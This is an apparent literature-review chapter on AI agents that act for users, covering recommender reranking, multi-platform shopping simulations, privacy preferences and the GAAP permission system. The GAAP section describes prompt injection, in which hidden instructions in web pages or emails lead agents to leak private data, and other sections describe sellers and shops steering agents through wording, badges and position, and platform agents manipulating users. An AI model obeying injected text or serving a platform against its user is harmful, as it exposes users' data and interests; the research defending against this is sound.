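The simplest kind of agent takes a service's recommendations and puts them in a different order. Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *InstructAgent*, describe one that is meant to act as a "protective shield" between a person and a recommender system. They also published it under the name iAgent. The user says what they want in ordinary language, and the agent takes three steps:

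1. A language model reads the request and writes down background knowledge that could help, searching the web if necessary.
2. It reorders the service's list using this knowledge, the product descriptions and the user's past choices.
3. The software checks that the new list contains the same products as the old one, because language models sometimes drop or invent items. If the lists differ, the model tries again.

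A fuller version also writes a profile of the user's tastes. To do this, it guesses which of two products the user chose, then sees the answer and the user's review. For each new request, it picks out the relevant parts of the profile. The profile uses only that person's data, whereas ordinary recommenders learn from all their customers together, so the most active customers can have too much influence on what everyone sees.

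Xu and colleagues tested the agent on records of 27,710 users from Amazon's book and film sections, Goodreads and Yelp. For each user, they mixed the most recent choice with nine random alternatives. The table shows how often each method ranked the real choice first. Random guessing would do so 10% of the time.

| Records | Best recommender using past choices alone | Best rival of any kind | Agent with a profile |
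|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon books | 11.5% | 30.7% | 35.1% |
| Amazon films and television | 34.5% | 35.0% | 46.4% |
| Goodreads | 18.5% | 21.6% | 31.0% |
| Yelp | 12.6% | 33.1% | 39.2% |

Averaged over the four datasets and four ranking measures, the agent scored 16.6% higher than the best rival. But the requests were written by GPT-4o-mini, not by users, and each was based on the user's review of the product the agent then had to find. Xu and colleagues removed the requests that revealed the most about the product, but a model could still use about half of the remaining ones to tell the right product from a random one. The recommenders in the second column were not given the requests, so their low scores mostly show how much the requests help. The best rivals on Amazon and Yelp did receive the requests, which makes them a fairer comparison.

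The claim that the agent reduces echo chambers has less support. Xu and colleagues inserted advertisements into the lists, and the agent's score for filtering them out was 77% for books and 88% for Yelp, against 70% and 76% for the best competing methods. The advertisements were random items from another field, such as films in a list of books. An agent should find those easier to spot than a hotel that paid for its place among similar hotels. The agent also did better on a ranking score weighted by popularity. However, an echo chamber develops as people repeatedly see similar things, and this test ranked only one list per person.

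Less active users, whom Xu and colleagues define as everyone outside the most active 20%, benefited from the agent. On Amazon books it ranked the right product first for 37.9% of them, 5.0 percentage points more than EasyRec, a recommender that also reads requests. Active users gained almost as much on Amazon books (4.6 points) and more on Yelp (13.1 points, against 6.2 for less active users). The agent seems to help both groups without especially protecting the less active one. Even the less active users had at least five recorded choices, so the study offers little evidence about newcomers.

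This kind of agent takes away a service's control over the order of its list, but the service still decides what is on it. In the test, the right product was always among the ten. If a booking service sends ten hotels that all have carpets, reordering them won't help a traveller with asthma.

### Finding what the list leaves out

*AgentRecommender* (Sato, 2026) gets round this limit without the service's cooperation. Many sites show related items on each product's page, such as Amazon's list of what customers also bought. The agent starts with the ten related items on the page the user is viewing. A language model picks the one most likely to lead towards what the user wants, and the agent opens that item's page in the background and adds its ten related items to the pool. After eight steps the pool contains up to 90 items, and the model picks ten to show.

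The user can ask for a kind of list that the service doesn't provide. Sato tested four such requests on three public datasets, with a standard recommender as the service. Each test involved 100 users.

| What the user wanted | Service's own list | AgentRecommender |
|---|---|---|
| Five films from before 1990 and five later ones | 0% of lists | 68% of lists |
| As many film genres as possible | 5.5 genres | 8.9 genres |
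| As many music genres as possible | 2.5 genres | 4.3 genres |
| Five household products under $19.99 and five at that price or above | 16% of lists | 64% of lists |

Sato also ran iAgent, which scored exactly the same as the service because it reorders the ten items without changing which ones they are. Most of the benefit came quickly, and even one extra page made a large difference. On household products the success rate levelled off at around 60%, probably because the model was given only product names and had to guess the prices. An agent in real use could read the prices from the page.

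These figures measure the variety of the lists. Sato didn't ask anyone whether they liked the results or measure how relevant the added items were.

An agent like this could make a booking service's bias easier to see, because the traveller could compare the official list with the other hotels on the site. It also limits the service more than reordering does. But the agent finds those hotels through links that the service provides and could remove. It also doesn't penalise the service, which earns its commission whichever of its hotels the traveller books.

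### Asking every service at once

An agent that questions several services doesn't depend on any one of them for its list. Hong, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *The User Asks, Platforms Compete*, simulated a market of this kind with six shopping platforms. They started from real Amazon reviews of musical instruments, video games and sports equipment, and hid the last product that each customer had rated four or five stars. The hidden product served as an example of something the customer would like. Each round had four stages:

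1. A language model that knows the hidden product writes a plausible request for something like it. The user's agent, which doesn't know the product, turns the request and the customer's earlier purchases into a short statement of need and sends it to every platform.
2. Each platform picks one product from its own catalogue and writes up to three sentences recommending it.
3. The agent ranks the six offers and shows the user the top three, with a reason for each.
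4. A simulated user buys one of the three or nothing. After a purchase, a language model writes the user's review, which the agent can use in later rounds.

Hong and colleagues counted how often the hidden product was among the offers, how often it made the shortlist, how often it came first and how often the user bought it. For comparison, they had users enter one platform at random and choose from three of its products.

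The hidden product was available in about a fifth of cases when the user entered one platform, and in nearly nine-tenths when the agent queried all six. Users with an agent bought it 4.2 to 4.8 times as often as users without one. Almost all of this difference came from availability, since users bought the product at fairly similar rates with or without an agent once it was among the offers.

The size of the gap follows largely from how Hong and colleagues set up the market. They gave each product a home platform and a 10% chance of also being on each of the other five, so the average product was on 1.5 platforms. In 80% of cases, a platform that stocked the hidden product was certain to offer it. In the rest, it might still find the product by ordinary search. Leaving ordinary search aside, a user who enters one platform at random has a 1.5/6 × 80%, or 20%, chance of being offered the product.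 With an agent that reaches all six platforms, the home platform fails to offer it 20% of the time and each of the others fails 92% of the time. All six fail in 0.2 × 0.92⁵, or 13%, of cases, so the agent receives the product in the other 87%.

If every platform stocked everything, the same calculation would give 80% for one platform and almost 100% for six. The traveller's case is probably closer to this, because the large booking sites list many of the same hotels. People also don't choose sites at random, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. The agent's advantage should be greatest where each service offers things the others don't.

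Asking every platform can also make a product less likely to reach the shortlist. When Hong and colleagues raised the number of platforms from 6 to 24 and kept the shortlist at three, the hidden product was among the offers 8.0 percentage points more often. But it made the shortlist 13.6 points less often, and users bought it 13.0 points less often. The number of platforms offering it had more than doubled, but the total number of offers had quadrupled.

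A longer shortlist didn't help much. With six platforms, lengthening the shortlist from one product to six increased how often users were shown the hidden product by 37.7 points, but increased how often they bought it by only 2.2 points. Purchases rose so little because the extra places were at the bottom of the list and users mostly bought from the top.

The fall in purchases doesn't necessarily mean users in the larger market were worse off. The hidden product was one good answer among several, and 24 platforms may have offered others just as good. Still, the agent's ranking and any means of influencing it matter more as the market grows.

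### Persuading the agent

Unlike a shop's own recommender, the agent in this market has data on only one customer, so it has to rely on general knowledge, product descriptions and information from the platforms. Hong and colleagues gave the platforms three styles of recommendation. Strict platforms stuck to the evidence and mentioned drawbacks, balanced ones gave the main benefit and any important drawback, and exaggerating ones wrote enthusiastically and played drawbacks down. None could invent facts about a product.

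With two platforms of each kind, the exaggerating platforms made a third of the offers and took 73–78% of first places. Hong and colleagues also ran the market with identical catalogues. In 87.3% of those rounds, the agent's first choice was a product that platforms with different styles had recommended, and the exaggerated version won in 97.5% of these cases. A traveller's agent might therefore book a hotel that appears on every booking site through whichever site praises it most.

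Exaggeration also made people buy more. When all six platforms exaggerated, users almost always bought something, and did so about 10 percentage points more often than when all six were strict. A service that judged its recommendations only by sales would count this as a success.

### A record of broken claims

Hong and colleagues then let the agent keep a record of each platform. After a purchase, a language model compares the platform's claim with the user's review, rates the claim's reliability as high, mixed or low, and adds a note of up to 30 words. The agent keeps the last ten entries for each platform and uses them when it ranks new offers.

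The record rates platforms on honesty, so a platform can get a high rating even when the customer is unhappy with the product. In one case, a user wanted a guitar speaker, and a platform offered a bass speaker with a warning that it might sound different. The user disliked the sound and returned it, but the platform received a high rating because it had given the warning. Another platform got three mixed ratings for selling a bass case that was heavier than promised, a cable that was stiffer than promised and a capo that gripped less securely than promised. When it later called a tuner "perfect" and "effortless", the agent discounted the praise and ranked the tuner second, behind an offer from a platform with a better record.

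With the record, the exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell to 36–41%, and users bought the hidden product more often, by 5.8 percentage points. The agent achieved this without knowing which platforms had instructions to exaggerate. Outright broken claims were uncommon. Of the exaggerating platforms' entries, 51.3% were rated mixed and 41.5% high.

Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to accountability as Bovens defines it. The platform explains its offer, the agent checks the explanation against what happened, and the platform can lose its place as a result. But the penalty was mild. The exaggerating platforms made a third of the offers and still won slightly more than a third of first places, so a platform that wanted to come first would have had no reason to stop exaggerating. The outcome also depended on the model. In a smaller test on sports products, where GLM-5.2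 ranked the offers and judged the claims, the exaggerating platforms' share of first places fell from 45.7% to 22.0%, so a platform would have had a better chance of coming first by being honest.

The platforms in the simulation couldn't change their behaviour. A real booking service might become more honest to protect its record, or it might be careful until its record was good and then exaggerate about the expensive rooms. Hong and colleagues say that platforms may adapt, and leave this to future work.

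A record also takes time to build. During the first 50 rounds, the exaggerating platforms took 56.7% of first places when each user's agent kept its own record, and 39.3% when all users shared one. In rounds 101–200, the difference was less than 5 percentage points. The rounds were divided among 12 simulated users, so each had made about eight requests by round 100. A traveller who books three trips a year would need almost three years to make that many. Sharing a record didn't lead to better purchases over the whole run, but it would matter more to someone who buys a certain kind of thing only once or twice.

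### Influence without a false claim

The record can catch a platform only if the platform's claims prove misleading. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) found that sellers and shops can influence an agent without making misleading claims. They built a mock online shop called ACES, which showed eight products in two rows of four. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to choose one for a typical customer.

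To see how sellers might respond, Allouah and colleagues recorded what each agent bought in 200 trials. They then picked one product and gave the product's features and every competitor's sales to another AI, which acted for the seller. They told this AI to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features. They then ran 200 more trials, changing only that description. The product's market share rose on average by 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 4.8 with Gemini and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

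Results varied widely around these averages. In 18 of the 24 combinations of product type and agent, the new description made no statistically significant difference. In the other six, the gains ranged from 9.0 to 23.6 points, with the largest when Gemini was choosing a phone cover. The seller's AI had only one attempt, and sellers who kept testing new versions might do better, though the gains might partly cancel out if all sellers did so.

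The shop could also influence the agents' choices through where it placed products. All three agents preferred the top row, and Claude picked the same product about five times as often in the middle of that row as in the bottom right-hand corner. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. The bias also remained when the web page was replaced with a plain ranked list, which is probably how a service would send its offers to an agent. A booking service's ranking can therefore still affect which offer is picked when an agent chooses for the traveller. Shuffling the offers before the model reads them, as Hong and colleagues did, should stop the service from exploiting the bias.

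A shop can also award badges to products. An "Overall Pick" badge raised the chance that an agent would choose a product from 10% to 19.9% with GPT-4.1, 24.3% with Claude and 42.6% with Gemini. A "Sponsored" label lowered it to about 8 or 9%. The agents marked down labelled advertising but favoured products the shop itself endorsed, and a shop could endorse whatever earns it the most.

A user model offers some protection here. When Allouah and colleagues told the agents to ignore position and put price first, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the badge, though some position bias remained. An agent that knows the traveller's budget and asthma has more information to choose by than one shopping for a typical person.

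These tactics are hard to see and even harder to penalise. A user who receives a decent stapler cannot tell that the agent would have picked another one if the description had been different. The seller has broken no promise, so it would still be rated as reliable in a record like Hong and colleagues'. The three models date from 2025 and newer ones may have different biases, but wording also influenced the more recent models in Hong and colleagues' study.

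### What simulated users can't show

In most of Hong and colleagues' experiments, a single model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, wrote the requests, recommendations and reviews, ranked the offers and decided what to buy. The Puda test of travel plans had a similar weakness. Hong and colleagues also tried three other models as agent and buyer, and the record reduced the advantage of exaggerating in each case.

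The reviews are a bigger problem because nobody used the products. A model wrote them after being given the platform's recommendation and told which product the customer had really liked. It was instructed to express disappointment when a product fell short of what the recommendation suggested, and to treat drawbacks the platform had disclosed as expected. These instructions favoured strict and balanced platforms, which partly explains their better records. The experiment shows that an agent can make good use of feedback that separates honest claims from inflated ones, but it can't show whether real customers provide such feedback. Many never write a review. A traveller with asthma who sleeps badly because of the carpet may blame street noise, and the hotel's claim to be suitable for people with asthma would then go unchallenged.

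A simulated buyer also has no habits or favourite shops, and can't regret a purchase a month later. Xu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues both measure success by whether an agent finds something that a person once chose, so an agent that found something better would get no credit. People often made those choices on Amazon, whose recommendations may have influenced what they chose.

Experiments with real people are possible but tend to find smaller effects. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit and X on a computer. A browser extension intercepted their feeds and sent the top 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server. For most participants, the server reordered, replaced or added posts before the feed appeared. The intervention lasted up to six months around the 2024 US presidential election and didn't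 require the platforms' cooperation.

The new feeds reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, but only by about 0.03 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Participants spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X. Their well-being didn't measurably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms than people with ordinary feeds did.

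That last result suggests that people may not enjoy a feed more just because someone other than the platform arranges it. But these participants hadn't asked for the change. The researchers and a panel of judges chose the five ranking methods, mainly to reduce political hostility, and the software assigned one to each person at random. People who had told their own agent what kind of feed they wanted might have liked their feeds better.

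## How well does a user's agent represent and protect the person?

A loyal agent can still book the wrong hotel because it is wrong about the traveller, or make a good booking but tell the hotel far more than the traveller wanted to share. Researchers have measured both mistakes, mostly in AI assistants with a memory, and neither is rare.

### Learning about a person from conversations

Few people will write a full description of themselves, so much of a user-held model will probably come from their conversations with assistants. Most tests of building a model from conversations use invented users and conversations written by a language model. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) instead used 550 real conversations from 50 people, with hired annotators judging the results.

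Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, read the conversations and listed the lasting facts and preferences stated or implied in them. Three annotators checked 1,983 of these entries, some from real conversations and some from three synthetic datasets. They doubted or rejected an additional 22% of the entries when the conversations were real. One likely reason is that synthetic conversations are made to display a profile, whereas real people ask for help with whatever they are doing.

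Of the uncertain entries, 53.9% generalised too far, for example by concluding from one translation request that someone was learning French. Another 16.1% confused the content of a task with facts about the user. When one user asked for a fictional cover letter, the model recorded that the user had five years of marketing experience. Similarly, if a traveller once asks about a colleague's nut allergy, the model could record the allergy as the traveller's own.

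Many of these errors can be fixed. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels and sent every entry it flagged back to the language model to revise or remove. In a trial with 250 entries, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%. In a separate test, the classifier caught 93% of the bad entries, but about four in ten of the entries it flagged were fine, so the revision may weaken or remove some true facts.

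The annotators could judge whether a conversation supported an entry, but not whether the entry was true. The dataset also identified users by IP address, so one "user" might be a family sharing a connection.

In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew conclusions from a person's exported ChatGPT history and linked each one to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 conclusions about themselves. They considered 77.2% accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5. They were more often curious than upset, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion.

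Some of the discomfort came from the tool's mistakes. One participant had pasted in a job description, and the tool treated a detail from it as true of the participant. It treated another person's single request as a habit, and she wanted to reply, "I only asked you one time." Twenty-two of the tool's conclusions were both inaccurate and uncomfortable.

Another 15 conclusions were accurate but made participants uncomfortable. They included a researcher's unpublished ideas and a conclusion about legal records that touched on someone's gender identity. Participants also thought that 23 of the 166 accurate conclusions weren't worth the system having. A user-held model therefore needs to let people restrict entries as well as correct them. These proportions may not be typical, because participants picked half of the conclusions for standing out and the tool picked the other half for being sensitive.

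### Choosing what matters

Most facts in even an accurate user model are irrelevant to a given task. Zhang and colleagues paired entries about real users with new requests and asked whether each entry should affect the answer. Each annotator selected about 20% of the entries, while five language models selected 40–60%. More than 60% of the entries the models selected were irrelevant according to most of the annotators. For example, one small model, Qwen3-4B, selected a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question.

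A second model would be a poor check on the first, because the models agreed with one another more than with the annotators (0.60 versus 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). An agent that makes this mistake while writing to a booking service may also disclose facts the service didn't need.

Training on the annotators' judgements helped here too. It raised the share of Qwen3-4B's chosen entries that were relevant from 27% to 61%, but lowered the share of relevant entries it found from 94% to 67%. This gives some support to the Stanford workshop report's advice to train small models to manage memory, since a model of this size can run on a personal computer. But missing a third of the relevant entries could be serious if one of them records the person's asthma.

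Finally, the five models wrote two answers to each request, one generic and one personalised using only the entries that annotators had judged relevant. The annotators rated the personalised answer no better than the generic one in 54.6% of cases. Language models used as judges gave the personalised answers higher scores than people did, and even the best judge's scores correlated with human ratings at only about 0.37. Several judges gave higher scores to answers that merely mentioned the user, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", which made almost no difference to the annotators' ratings.

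This is a reason for more caution about the Puda travel plans, which a language model also scored. However, the annotators were judging answers written for somebody else, and a stranger may see little value in a paragraph about carpets that the traveller would find decisive.

### A preference in the wrong place

A user may like jokes and emojis in everyday chat but not in a letter to the tax office. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell the difference. The benchmark has ten fictional users, each with about 150 facts and five preferences about how an assistant should write, such as its tone, format and use of nicknames. Models wrote to 39 kinds of formal recipient, such as a bank's loan officer, with all of this information in memory. On average, 1.7 of the five preferences suited the letter.

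The models applied most of the suitable preferences, but they also applied many unsuitable ones. For example, one message to an insurance agent opened with "It's Rambo here!" All the models could list the preferences correctly when asked, so the problem was judgement rather than memory. The table also shows the results when the researchers told the models to use only preferences that suited the task.

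| Model | Unsuitable preferences applied | The same, with the instruction | Suitable preferences applied | The same, with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% | 88.7% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% | 87.6% | 84.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 53.0% | 14.0% | 87.9% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% | 87.3% | 86.6% |

The instruction doesn't fully solve the problem, as Yoon and colleagues stress, but it helps a great deal for one paragraph of text. With 3.3 unsuitable preferences per letter, Gemini's mistakes fell from almost three per letter to about 0.4. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on who receives the letters.

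Reasoning before answering made models apply more preferences of both kinds. In a test with one Qwen model, reasoning helped only when combined with the instruction. Storing preferences in memory can also make the work itself worse. Gemini's letters scored 4.9 out of 5 for task completion when the memory held no preferences, and 3.7 when it did.

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more selective. But the test was easier than real life in one respect, because Yoon and colleagues removed every case on which their three annotators disagreed. A user-held model could avoid some of the difficulty by storing where each preference applies, as in the scope fields Liu and colleagues suggest. If a preference is stored as "jokes: friends only", ordinary code can leave it out before the AI model starts a letter to the bank.

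### Where people draw the line

Narayanan and colleagues hold that information should flow according to the norms of its setting, an idea from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. A description of a flow must specify the type of information, whom it is about, who sends it, who receives it, and on what terms. The traveller's agent follows the norms of booking a hotel if it tells the hotel about the asthma so that staff can prepare the room, but the hotel breaks those norms if it passes the same information to an advertiser.

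So an agent can't simply sort a person's data into private and public. Norms also describe what people in general expect, and individuals differ. For *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 14,850 decisions from 169 people about 60 imagined situations, such as a coach telling a close friend about an athlete's medical problem. Each participant played the sender, the recipient or the person concerned. They saw nine versions of each message, which varied in how much detail they gave and how easily someone could identify the person. The table shows how often participants found each version acceptable.

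| Level of detail | Person not identifiable | Partly identifiable | Fully identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 73.8% | 56.9% | 36.7% |
| Moderate | 67.6% | 51.0% | 33.3% |
| Very detailed | 55.9% | 44.4% | 29.2% |

Identifying the person in a general message lowered acceptance by 37 percentage points, about twice the 18-point drop from adding full detail to an anonymous message. An agent could therefore ask hotels about carpets anonymously and give the traveller's name only to the one it books, though that hotel could then connect the name with the question.

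All 60 situations came from a collection of disclosures that break privacy norms, but participants accepted half of the versions they saw. An agent that enforced only the general norm would therefore refuse many disclosures that its user would allow. A single setting for each person wouldn't work either, because every participant made different choices about what to accept in at least two situations. On average, a person's answers to about three of the nine versions changed from one situation to another.

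The situations in CIDER involved people sharing information with each other, and its participants may be stricter or looser with companies. Monteiro and colleagues found large differences between companies. Their participants rated their comfort at 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used a conclusion about them to improve its conversations, but at 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on it. Many had chosen the platform and felt they had made a deal with it that didn't cover anyone else.

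### Letting a model decide

If people's limits vary this much, an agent could try to learn them. Guo and colleagues gave 12 language models a person's answers for up to six situations and asked them to predict that person's nine answers for a new one. GPT-5.4 predicted 72.5% of answers correctly with six situations and 61.9% with no information about the person. Random guessing would score about 50%. The smallest models did worse, and Llama 3.1 8B never exceeded 59.7%.

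Giving the models someone's history also changed which mistakes they made. When a message was very detailed and fully identified the person, GPT-5.4 without any history almost always predicted a refusal. With history, it recognised far more cases in which the person would agree, but it wrongly predicted consent in 10% of refusals, up from 2%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model for which history reduced both kinds of mistake in every version. The models also often wrongly predicted that people would be happy to share information about themselves, which is most of what a user's agent handles.

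The better models usually run on a company's servers, so the traveller would have to show that company examples of what they want to hide. Guo and colleagues point out this conflict. They want better small models, but asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step didn't raise its accuracy.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to automate permissions by predicting what each person would choose to share. The researchers asked 205 people to train an imaginary assistant for tasks such as travel, shopping and tax. For each piece of data that a tool requested, participants could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no for that request only. The researchers then built a system that used a language model, o3-mini, to predict these choices from the person's earlier decisions, age group and attitudes to AI. The model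 also received high-confidence predictions from a second program that looked for people with similar habits.

The system matched participants' decisions 85.1% of the time, but a program that allowed every request would have scored 69%, because participants had allowed that share of the requests in the test. The system scored 66.9% when it had none of a person's earlier decisions, and 77.7% when it had decisions from one to four tasks. The test also left out answers that applied only once, which made up more than half of all answers about necessary data and were probably the ones people were least sure about.

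The errors that matter most also don't show up in averages. The system would have shared 15.2% of the data that people never wanted to share, and 28.6% when the data was their travel history. For payment details, it mostly made the opposite mistake and refused 87.5% of the requests that people would have allowed. Those refusals protect the traveller's card but prevent the agent from booking anything.

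Wu and colleagues could raise accuracy to 94.4% by using only the system's most confident predictions. These covered 25.9% of requests, so the person would still have to decide the other three-quarters. Comparing people with one another added little accuracy, since o3-mini scored 84.4% with only the individual's own data. The traveller could therefore keep their decisions out of a shared pool with little loss of accuracy, although wrongful sharing would rise from 15.2% to 17.9%.

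Even a system that perfectly predicts people's choices might not protect them. Almost all participants (97%) agreed at least once to share something the task didn't need, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of requests. When they mistakenly believed a piece of data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time. A system that learns from these decisions learns to overshare too.

### Enforcing permissions outside the model

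Another approach leaves decisions with the user and has ordinary code enforce them. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, present GAAP, short for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy. It assumes that the language model may make mistakes or even be hostile. If the traveller's agent ran inside GAAP, a booking would go like this:

1. The traveller asks for a room without typing any private details into the request.
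2. The language model writes a plan that refers to private data by name, such as "date of birth", without seeing the values.
3. A simple program carries out the plan. It fetches each value from a private database and attaches a label to it, and anything the plan derives from that value gets the same label.
4. Before a message goes out, GAAP checks whether the traveller has allowed this recipient to have each labelled item. If there is no rule yet, it asks the traveller and can save the answer for next time.
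5. GAAP logs what it sent. If the hotel later returns a confirmation, GAAP labels it with the traveller's details that it may contain, so the agent can't forward them to someone else by accident.

GAAP treats the company that runs the language model as one more recipient. The model can't read the asthma note unless the traveller allows it, and GAAP records any access in its log. Most of the memory systems described earlier have no such barrier between a person's data and the model provider.

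The benefit is clearest when someone tries to trick the agent. Web pages, emails and files can contain hidden instructions for AI models, and a model that follows them may send private data to a stranger. Stanley and colleagues tried seven attacks of this general kind on 20 tasks, and GAAP blocked all of them. They also tested two defences that rely on a model's judgement. In one, a second model approved each action, and in the other, Conseca, an isolated model wrote rules for the task. Five of the seven attacks succeeded against each defence in at least some tasks. Hidden text that misleads the agent can also mislead a reviewing model, whereas GAAP's check doesn't interpret the text.

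On 157 tasks from two public test sets, GAAP's protection raised the average cost of running the model from about 18 to 51 cents per task, and the average time from 28 to 188 seconds. GAAP completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent on one set and 10% fewer on the other, where tasks more often took unexpected turns. In one case, the plan barred the agent from repeating a purchase, so it gave up when the shop asked for a one-time code and a second try.

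GAAP also interrupts people more than Conseca does, with an average of 1.5 questions per task compared with 0.2. Without saved answers, the average would have been 3.8, and one task needed 57 questions. Someone who answers "yes" 57 times has probably stopped reading the questions, and Wu and colleagues found that people overshare even when they answer only 20. GAAP guarantees that the agent stays within the traveller's permissions, even if those permissions are unwise. It doesn't stop a tricked agent from booking the wrong hotel if no private data leaks in the process.

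Its rules are cruder than the norms in Nissenbaum's theory. A saved rule specifies an item and a recipient but no purpose. If the traveller lets a hotel chain see the asthma note for one booking, the rule also lets the chain see the note for a marketing survey next year, unless the traveller chose to allow access just once.

GAAP also cannot distinguish a vague message from a revealing one. Suppose a model reads the asthma note and writes "a room without carpets, please". The request still carries the asthma label, so GAAP asks whether the hotel may have the asthma note. This is cautious because the hotel might guess the reason, but the people in CIDER were far more willing to share a vague, anonymous version than a detailed one with a name. The traveller could avoid the problem by saving "no carpets" as a separate item, much as the owner of a Solid pod has to write a second document with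 a vaguer budget. The traveller would also need to name the item carefully, because the language model sees every item's name.

The two approaches can be combined. Stanley and colleagues note that an AI could answer GAAP's questions for the user, but the guarantee would be lost. A sensible compromise would let a prediction system answer only when its confidence is high and the data is harmless, such as a taste in films, and leave questions about health and money to the traveller. A wrong guess would then be saved as a rule that the traveller can find and revoke. If the model instead decided as it went along, the traveller would have to search its conversation with a hotel to find the same mistake.

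### Everything in one place

These errors become more serious when one store holds everything about a person. Twelve of the 18 participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study objected to conclusions that crossed from one part of their life into another. The researchers call this context collapse. One participant used ChatGPT mainly for work and didn't think it needed to remember anything about family. A context layer combines these parts of a person's life on purpose, because combining them makes it useful to several assistants.

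More entries also mean more chances to disclose the wrong one. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of wrongly disclosing any given entry during a task, and that these mistakes are independent. If it can see 20 entries about travel, the chance of at least one wrong disclosure is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%. If it can see 200 entries about the traveller's whole life, the chance is 87%, and a disclosed entry may be about a divorce instead of a seat preference. Real mistakes aren't independent, but the example shows how much a store could reduce the risk by filtering entries before the model chooses, as Alice's authorisation service could.

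A false entry also spreads further in a shared model. If a booking service wrongly concludes that the traveller has a nut allergy and keeps this in its own model, the mistake affects only bookings on that site. In a shared model, it can reach the airline, the insurer and the pharmacy, and each may copy it into its own records. If those services can write to the store, as the mathematics platforms can in the Stanford design, the airline might report the allergy back as its own observation. The store would then have two sources for the same false claim. A shared model lets the traveller find the error in one place, but correcting it there doesn't correct the copies.

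Theft is worse for a similar reason, since records can reveal more together than apart. A thief who gets both a traveller's list of trips and their address book knows where the traveller lives and when the house will be empty. The traveller's store might be better protected than the average hotel's computer, but the hotel, the airline and the insurer still keep their own records, so the store is an additional target.

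Compartments with separate keys would limit the damage, as separate pods do, if an agent gets only the keys it needs for a task. To book a hotel, the agent would open the travel compartment and leave the health and money compartments closed. The asthma note is in the health compartment, so the traveller would have to copy "no carpets" into the travel compartment first. Otherwise, the agent would book the damp basement again.

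## Whose interests does the intermediary serve?

An agent with a perfect model of the traveller might still book the damp basement if the hotel paid it a commission. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) ask whether an intermediary represents one party or acts as a go-between, whose interests it advances, and how far it sets the terms on which the two sides deal with each other. A lawyer represents a client, and a matchmaker is a go-between. Amazon and Google are also go-betweens, but they pursue their own interests and largely decide what buyers and sellers can do.

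A platform agent is an AI agent that such a company controls and designs to serve the company. An agent advocate represents only its user, and could run on the user's own computer or in an encrypted private cloud. Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to cause four kinds of harm:

- **Surveillance:** Targeted advertising relies on statistical patterns and rarely sways any one person. An agent that knows its user like a close friend could manipulate that user much more precisely.
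- **Markets:** The agent can favour its owner's products, or those of sellers who pay. People who delegate their shopping also stop checking for themselves, and the longer an agent has known them, the harder it is to leave.
- **Attention:** The agent chooses what its user reads and how to describe it, and can approve or disapprove of the user's tastes.
- **Rules:** The company can make the agent refuse whatever breaks the company's rules, whether or not the rules are fair.

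They think this will happen by default, because the large companies already have the users, the data and billions in AI spending to recover. To prevent it, they want governments to provide computing power and capable models that no platform owns. They also want competition rules that stop platforms from shutting out other companies' agents, and open standards for how agents identify themselves and communicate. Clearinghouses would watch transactions between agents for fraud and collusion. A clearinghouse would be another intermediary, but they expect that doing only one job would keep it from becoming a platform. But card networks also do one job, and shops have complained about their fees for decades.

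Kapoor and colleagues answer three objections. One is that platform agents may never matter much, because agents could stay unreliable, websites could block them, or people could prefer convenient agents. They reply that moving towards advocates is justified even if only some of the expected harm occurs. The doubt about reliability has weakened since 2025, now that agents shop and run errands.

Another objection is that advocates aren't feasible. Nobody can yet guarantee an AI's loyalty, earlier attempts to decentralise the internet mostly failed, and a company that builds advocates has the same profit motive as any other. Proponents reply that the measures above would help, and that agents have an advantage over earlier projects. An agent can combine several social media feeds without anyone else having to join a new network, so a small company can start alone. This is a good answer to the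 history of failure, but it doesn't address the profit motive, because cheap computing power helps a company start but doesn't determine how it earns money later. Their closest answer to that problem is a credential certifying that an agent has a fiduciary duty to its user.

Advocates would do nothing about crime, lost jobs or accidents among many interacting agents. Kapoor and colleagues accept this but call advocates "a pareto improvement" on the default, meaning a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. That claim is too strong, because advocates are meant to take power and revenue from platforms.

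Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* that a service built for its own goals cannot also be the user's trusted agent. If a company trains a model to increase revenue, a better model is better at increasing revenue. During a long task, the model can do this without giving bad advice, by picking the default provider, leaving out an option or making a competitor harder to use. Each choice can look reasonable while the small biases add up.

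The "cannot" holds only when the user's goals conflict with the service's. If the best hotel for the traveller also pays the highest commission, an agent working for the service will book the same room as one working for the traveller.

### Three hotels

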